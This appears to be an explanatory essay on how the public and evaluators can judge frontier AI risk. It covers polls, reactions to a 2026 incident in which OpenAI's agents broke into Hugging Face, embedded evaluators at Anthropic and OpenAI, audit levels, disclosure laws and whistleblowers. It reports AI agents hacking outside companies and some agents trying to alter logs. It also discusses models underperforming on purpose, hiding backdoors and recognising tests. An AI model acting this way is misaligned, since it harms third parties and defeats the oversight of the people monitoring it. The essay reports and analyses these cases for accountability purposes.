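The public was much more worried than experts about jobs and human contact, but slightly less worried about false information. Truck-driving jobs were an exception, perhaps because many people think of AI as a chatbot and don't connect it with vehicles.

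Experts' trust in companies varied with where they worked. According to the Pew Research Center, 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business.

The sample of experts represents only those who replied, and both surveys took place before most of the progress that Karpathy described. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76%, compared with 24% of the public). Part of the difference in enthusiasm may therefore come from different prospects rather than different knowledge, since an AI researcher and a call-centre worker could both be right about their own future.

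By 2026, experts shared at least one of the public's worries. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The experts were still more hopeful overall, with 58% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. That 42% is far above Pew's figures for the public, which is another reason not to rely heavily on any single poll.

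These polls are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risks. Someone who says they are concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of a lost job, a fake photograph or the end of civilisation. Experts can also be optimistic about AI in daily life and still see a serious chance of disaster.

### How people read the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, almost everyone had to rely on the two companies' accounts. Some people read OpenAI's announcement as an admission of failure and others as marketing. The two readings are compatible, because a company can report a real failure in flattering terms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, read it both ways in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He noted that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that might have prevented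 the attack, and agreed with a software engineer who thought the report read like marketing, but still concluded that the incident should be a wake-up call.

The usual reply to the marketing theory also depends on trusting the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that OpenAI was unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for the pause was Altman's own statement in an interview. The post concedes that the argument would fail if OpenAI had needed the pause for some other reason.

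Hugging Face also had a message to promote, because its business benefits when open-weight models become more popular. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts that credited an open Chinese model with a "heroic stand" against OpenAI's agents. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the agents had already achieved their goal, and the open model only helped to analyse the records afterwards. A reader who distrusted OpenAI and relied on the victim's account instead would also have been misled, though in a different way.

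People also used this one incident to answer questions that need far more data. Some took it as proof that current methods for making models behave well do not work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that OpenAI might never have applied those methods to some of the models involved. The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have been reassured by how little damage the agents did. Astral Codex Ten compared this to expecting a mild hurricane because the first cloud brought only light rain. Both objections are sound. To estimate how often such attacks will happen or how bad they will be, outsiders would need to know how many tests the companies run and what happened in the rest of them.

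The same problem affects comparisons between companies. One commentator, Fiora Starlight, blamed the incident on how OpenAI trains its models, while the more common view was that all developers were about equally reckless and OpenAI had been unlucky. Even if several companies take the same risks, one of them has to have the first public accident. Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had hacked three companies makes bad luck look like a larger part of the explanation.

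Videos of chatbots failing at easy questions mislead in a similar way. A free model's mistake shows very little about what the best model can do. Benchmark scores are better evidence, but they are much duller than a mistake that is funny, quick to watch and easy to check at home.

People reached opposite judgements even from undisputed facts. Marcus saw the missing safeguards as a reason to treat the attack as a worst case. Beth Barnes of METR thought OpenAI deserved credit for testing models that rarely refuse requests, because the public benefits from learning what such models can do and the company takes on extra risk to find out. An outsider's view of the tests will depend largely on whether they think OpenAI was being responsible or careless in running them.

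Within weeks of the attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing The Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had secretly organised the letter. Astral Codex Ten, which welcomed the letter, put the chance of this at perhaps 30%. People who can't assess the technical case for slowing down have little to go on except who is asking and what they might gain, even though the letter's origin doesn't affect whether its proposal is wise.

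### Who should bear the risk

The public arguably doesn't need to understand AI to judge who should bear its risks. People who live below a dam can insist that its owner pay for flood damage without knowing how to calculate the strength of concrete. They need engineers to estimate how likely the dam is to fail, but not to decide how much danger they should accept for someone else's profit.

The public and the experts in Pew's surveys disagreed sharply about AI's benefits but gave nearly the same answers about regulation and personal control. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) adds a third group, "resisters", to Karpathy's two. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it, so better information would not necessarily win them over. Marcus proposes holding companies legally responsible for the harm they cause, which a voter can support without deciding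 whether OpenAI exaggerated.

But the facts matter again when someone has to choose a policy. In a survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Which of these makes sense depends partly on how many jobs AI will eliminate. Relying on legal liability doesn't remove the need to estimate risks either. A developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a pandemic, so a government has to decide in advance how much precaution to require against harms of that size, and it can't do that well without some idea of how likely they are.

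People also cannot object to a risk they do not know they are bearing. Hugging Face could not object to OpenAI's hacking tests in July because it did not know the tests put it in danger.

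## Ways to give outsiders better evidence

Hugging Face might have had warning of the July 2026 attack if an independent evaluator had worked inside OpenAI, a law had required prompt reports, or an employee had felt free to speak. Evaluators, reporting laws and whistleblowers bring out different information, most of which reaches a regulator or a company's board rather than the public.

### What each kind of access allows

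*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to a model, information about it and time to study it. The narrowest access lets an evaluator send the model requests and read its replies. If the model does something dangerous, the evaluator knows that the product can do it, but if the model doesn't, the safeguards may have stopped it.

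An evaluator learns more from a "helpful-only" version of the model with the filters turned off. If that version also fails a task, refusals are not the reason. The model's written reasoning can help the evaluator tell real inability from deliberate underperformance. But the result still depends on how well the evaluator writes prompts. These tests also do not reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

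With "grey-box" access, an evaluator can also fine-tune the model or see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who could only read replies would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can run the model once on the answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely it is. This calculation covers only one wording, so the total chance of a dangerous answer is higher.

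"White-box" access lets an evaluator read and change the model's internal signals. This can expose abilities that tests of the model's replies miss. An evaluator also needs this access to suppress the signals that appear when a model recognises a test.

Developers can also share internal documents. Transcripts of a developer's own tests can show whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly designed test. Training records can show how much material on dangerous subjects got past the developer's filters. A developer that won't share them can instead give an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation reveals no secrets, and a specific false statement is riskier for a company than silence, but the evaluator still has to take the company's word.

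Interviews with staff help evaluators learn what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer might mention an ignored alert or an abandoned test that the evaluator would never have thought to ask about. The evaluator then needs records to confirm the engineer's account, since one person's memory may be wrong.

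These measures are of little use if evaluators don't have enough time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

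Developers object, with some reason, that access creates security risks. Token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, a list of ways past the safeguards would help criminals, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's methods to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

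Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. A developer can also let evaluators study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. These measures take staff time, but they address most of the security concerns about letting in a few experts. They don't address the concerns about publishing everything those experts see.

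### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers of an evaluation need to know how far the evaluator relied on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. At the first, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and security. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

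Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. An audit today can catch mistakes, weak reasoning and careless exaggeration, but a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed.

Audits can also become outdated within days or weeks because developers change their models, software and permissions so often. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer apply. It also recommends that auditors combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and look again after a major release or a serious incident. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain influence under such a scheme, so their admission that the higher levels are out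 of reach is more credible.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it received broad access to the company. For one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also cut any part of their review or veto it altogether. It cut nothing, but a veto weakens even the reviews that are published, because readers can't tell how many critical ones the company has blocked.

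In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but it can no longer veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

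METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what deep access can add. It examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

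METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the case that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the benchmark figures alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the rate.

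Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, since a description of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor do it. METR was free to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the hidden evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. They still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

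Redactions had mattered less in February and March, when METR assessed four companies' internal models. It reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. This may be because a company can describe evidence of a model's misbehavior without helping a rival more easily than it can disclose the speed of its research, which is among its most valuable secrets.

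METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been less likely to publish either judgement.

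### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

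| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate test of its monitoring is planned | The first phase covers one training run |
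| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | It can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal signals of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask for delays in publication. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will disclose every request for access that OpenAI declines.

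The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question management even when the public can't, but that helps only if it acts on the findings.

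Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make models safer, but a contractor's favourable verdict is weaker evidence than an independent one.

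Critics also say that the assessors can't speak freely to enough people. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees with the most worrying concerns from speaking up. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to interview others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

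By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in open dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Without seeing the full agreement, outsiders can't tell who is right. Apollo risked its relationship with OpenAI by complaining, which makes the complaint more credible. Because Apollo had the right to discuss its working conditions, the public heard about the problem months before any report was due.

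### Whether to trust the evaluators

Relying on evaluators with privileged access means trusting them instead of the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

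The strongest objection is that embedded evaluators lack a regulator's authority. Dario Amodei has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR refuses payment, but it still depends on the company's goodwill to keep its access. The staffing is also thin. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

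METR does provide some check on AI companies. It has published disagreements with Anthropic that the company presumably didn't want published. But an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work is better evidence than a company's own report, but weaker than an inspection by someone with legal powers.

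*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors would make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. A body modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

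Another remedy is to publish more of the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra, who works with METR, also thinks auditing is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to check, and there is no agreed standard. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their data and methods as possible.

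Publishing evidence would let rival companies copy safety measures that work, bring in scientists who would suffer from a disaster but gain little from faster progress, and show which evaluators are competent. Cotra says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff. The assessment of Anthropic six weeks after Cotra's essay fell well short because of its redactions. Publishing works best for incidents that are over, and worst for current research that a competitor would like to copy.

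Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers don't need to know about the first team's personal ties.

### Government testing bodies

Governments can solve some of these problems, because their testers don't depend on companies for money and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about who might misuse them. The best-known testing bodies are Britain's AISI and the American CAISI. AISI began without legal power to demand access to a model, and its tests before release have relied on the developers' agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

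A testing body's access therefore depends on what it has negotiated. A company may give it a model with weaker safeguards, as AISI received for some of its studies, but can still withhold training data or its newest internal model. Testers must also protect trade secrets and avoid publishing instructions for attacks. The two institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and AISI has since published success rates for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI didn't need permission to run DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on which it published detailed reports, because anyone can download their weights.

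A government can also vouch for evidence that would be dangerous to publish, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. But governments have their own secrets and political interests, and the White House has not published its framework for evaluating frontier AI.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model if other information is insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market. It can demand access to the model and its source code, appoint independent experts, and fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission still needs staff who know what to look for.

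### What the law makes developers disclose

The main disclosure laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The code of practice explains the AI Act in detail.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same, after amendments | General-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
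| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and similar reports | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the safety documents |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | The same | The full safety framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
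| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times California's threshold for training compute and fifty times the EU's. The laws clearly cover the largest models. For smaller models, regulators depend on developers to tell them whether a model is covered, because the companies keep their compute figures private. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

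SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also say how far outside evaluators took part in these assessments, though they don't have to use any. The law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because developers can be penalized for dishonest claims, outsiders have more reason to believe what they say.

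Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but in California they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A regulator or court could therefore check later whether companies had redacted honestly.

The public mostly cannot see incident reports, or the quarterly summaries of internal use that California and New York require. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Beginning in 2027, the office must produce an anonymised summary each year, which may show how many serious incidents developers reported but not which companies they involved.

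The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. It can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, but some agents tried to alter logs during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI might therefore have had to report it, though its lawyers would have had grounds to dispute that.

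Enforcement is at an early stage. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI disagreed with this reading of the framework. The published framework was useful because it gave outsiders a text to check the company's conduct against. But only the state's attorney general can sue under that part of the law, so the group could complain but not sue.

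California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small compared with what these companies spend. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company would probably worry more about the lawsuits and lost customers that a finding against it might bring. The European fines are a more serious threat, since a company with €50 billion in sales could be fined 3% of that, or €1.5 billion.

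Developers can show that they comply with the EU Act by following the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories are generally expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access, which regulators have no obligation to adopt. They range from queries and basic information for a minor update to full access to the weights and detailed records for a large jump in ability.

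### Whistleblowers

A company's official reports contain what it chooses or is required to put in them. Employees may also know about a warning that managers dismissed or a test that the company abandoned. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter said that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and limits, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of various risks. It said that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

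The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to go public if that failed. Departing OpenAI employees had risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company, which dropped the practice only after journalists exposed it in May 2024.

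SB 53 now gives some employees what the letter asked for. A developer may not punish them for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, even if the danger doesn't involve breaking any law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

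However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify. It also does not cover telling a journalist, so the sources who spoke to Mills about unreleased models could not count on SB 53 to protect them.

European law covers more people and more ways of speaking out. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected workers, contractors and former employees who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects those who go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive only covers reports of breaches of law, so an employee in Europe who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have less protection than a safety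 researcher in California.

Legal protection usually helps only after someone has lost a job and sues to get it back. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that the three said afterwards they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. The dismissals don't show that OpenAI was punishing dissent, but colleagues who suspect it was may hesitate to speak to an assessor.

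Whistleblowing also depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Legal protections would not have led OpenAI's staff to report the alert of 27 June, because they had not recognised the danger.
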